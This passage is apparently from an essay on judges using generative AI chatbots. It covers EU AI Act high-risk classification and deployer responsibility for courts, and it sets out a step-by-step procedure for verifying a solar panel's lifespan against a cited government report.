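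Training for judges can go out of date quickly. The German court presidents propose teaching judges that generative AI produces text from probabilities and is unsuitable as a search engine. The point about probabilities is still accurate. The advice about search is good for a model that answers without searching the web, but many chatbots now search it and link to what they find. The presidents' April 2026 paper also calls OpenAI's o1 a current model, although OpenAI had released it in 2024 and several generations had followed.

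A habit such as opening the linked page before using a figure will last longer than a lesson about one product's weaknesses, but judges can't learn from training which of a model's fluent answers are wrong.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes most of its duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, these include systems intended for use by or on behalf of a judicial authority to help it research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. The Act's list of prohibited practices does not include software that decides cases by itself, but a recital states that the final decision must remain a human activity.

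Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. According to the German court presidents, preparation can include indexing and research, but not every kind of help counts. They report disagreement over software that sorts the parties' statements into disputed and undisputed facts. Users may trust the sorting too much, and point 8(a) expressly mentions help with facts.

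On that reasoning, the exception could reasonably cover a tool that finds an official report for the judge to read, but not one whose figure the judge uses directly in an award of damages, because that figure changes the outcome.

If a court's system is high-risk, the court must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and, as a public body, assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. It must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. Developers must state how accurate the system is, but the German presidents complain that the Act does not settle how to measure accuracy. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

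It is doubtful whether any of this covers one judge who types a question into ChatGPT. Van Duin and Rietveld treat the use of general-purpose models in court as high-risk when it influences the judge's decision. But Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the general public for almost any purpose. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which are the heaviest in the Act. That could plausibly apply to a court that officially adopted a chatbot for researching facts, but imposing those duties over a single query about solar panels seems strange.

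It is also unclear who would be responsible. The German presidents think that a judge is normally not the "deployer", the Act's term for whoever uses a system under their own authority. In their view, the judge's employer, a German state, is the deployer if it approved the use, or if it issued no rules and the judge used the tool for assigned work. A judge may become the deployer only by breaking an express rule that the employer had taken steps to enforce. States therefore have a good reason to write rules, since without them they could be responsible for whatever their judges use.

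The Act therefore offers the least protection where the solar-panel problem arose. A court that buys a specialised system and tests it carefully will have many duties, while a judge who privately queries a chatbot may have none under these provisions. The parties still have their right to be heard, however the Act classifies the chatbot.

### The lifespan of a 2009 panel, step by step

Suppose a Dutch judge is hearing the dispute between the two neighbours today and needs to know the average lifespan of a solar panel from 2009. In the procedure below, the chatbot's answer, the parties' replies and the two company web pages are invented, but the government report is real (Jansen, Favrin and van Oppen, 2026).

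| Step | What happens | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the fact | The judge wants to know how long sound panels from 2009 usually keep working, leaving out those that owners remove early | No figure yet |
| 2. Ask the parties | The judge asks for a data sheet, a warranty or an agreed figure, but they have none | No figure yet |
| 3. Write down a range | The judge guesses 20 to 35 years | The judge's general knowledge |
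| 4. Ask an approved chatbot with web search | In a new conversation, without names or a suggested number, the judge asks for official or independent reports; the chatbot answers "25 to 30 years" with three links | The model |
| 5. Open the links | An installer gives 30 years without a source, a manufacturer offers a 25-year warranty, and the government report puts the technical life at well over 25 years | The report, for a minimum of 25 years |
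| 6. Search without the chatbot | The judge looks for a good source that contradicts the report and finds none | The report |
| 7. Write to the parties | The judge sends them the passage and the transcript, proposes 25 years and allows two weeks for comments | The report, subject to their comments |
| 8. Decide | Both neighbours accept 25 years | The parties' agreement |
| 9. Keep a record | The judgment cites the report and the replies, and the transcript stays in the file | The parties' agreement |

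The model is no longer the source once the judge reads the report at step 5, because the judge could then defend the minimum of 25 years without mentioning the model. The number changes along with the citation, since none of the three pages supports the original judge's figure of 27.5 years.

If none of the links had supported a figure, the judge could have used nothing from the chatbot and would have had to look elsewhere or leave the owner to prove the lifespan.

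The neighbours might also disagree at step 7. If one of them shows that these panels are badly cracked, the judge needs evidence about this roof, because a general report can't establish how long they will last. The procedure also doesn't make the 25-year figure suitable for judicial notice, since panels from 2009 may differ from panels in general. But both neighbours can read the report and argue about it.

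Van Duin and Rietveld doubt that any protocol could include every condition for responsible use and still be practical. They conclude that if courts cannot develop workable safeguards, judges should not use generative AI at all for now. This is a serious objection to using it for whole judgments, but it is less persuasive for a single fact, because most of the nine steps are ones a careful judge would also take when using a search engine.

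### Whether judges follow the rules

The evidence on whether judges follow disclosure and verification rules comes mostly from individual cases and is not encouraging. Padilla missed the wrong statute although he wrote that he had checked ChatGPT's answers, and the drafts behind the two withdrawn American rulings had not gone through the usual reviews. Deahl published his questions about the dog, though apparently no rule required it.

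These cases are a poor guide to how often judges comply, because a judge who checks an AI's answer and cites only the underlying page leaves no record of having used AI. The German court presidents warn that efficiency targets, staffing formulas and performance reviews could pressure judges to use AI. The same pressure would make judges less likely to check its answers.

Researchers could take a random sample of 200 published judgments that rely on a general figure, such as a lifespan or a price, and check whether each one names a source that supports it. If all 200 did, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of such judgments lack such a source. This would show how often the parties receive a number they cannot trace, but not how many judges had used a chatbot.
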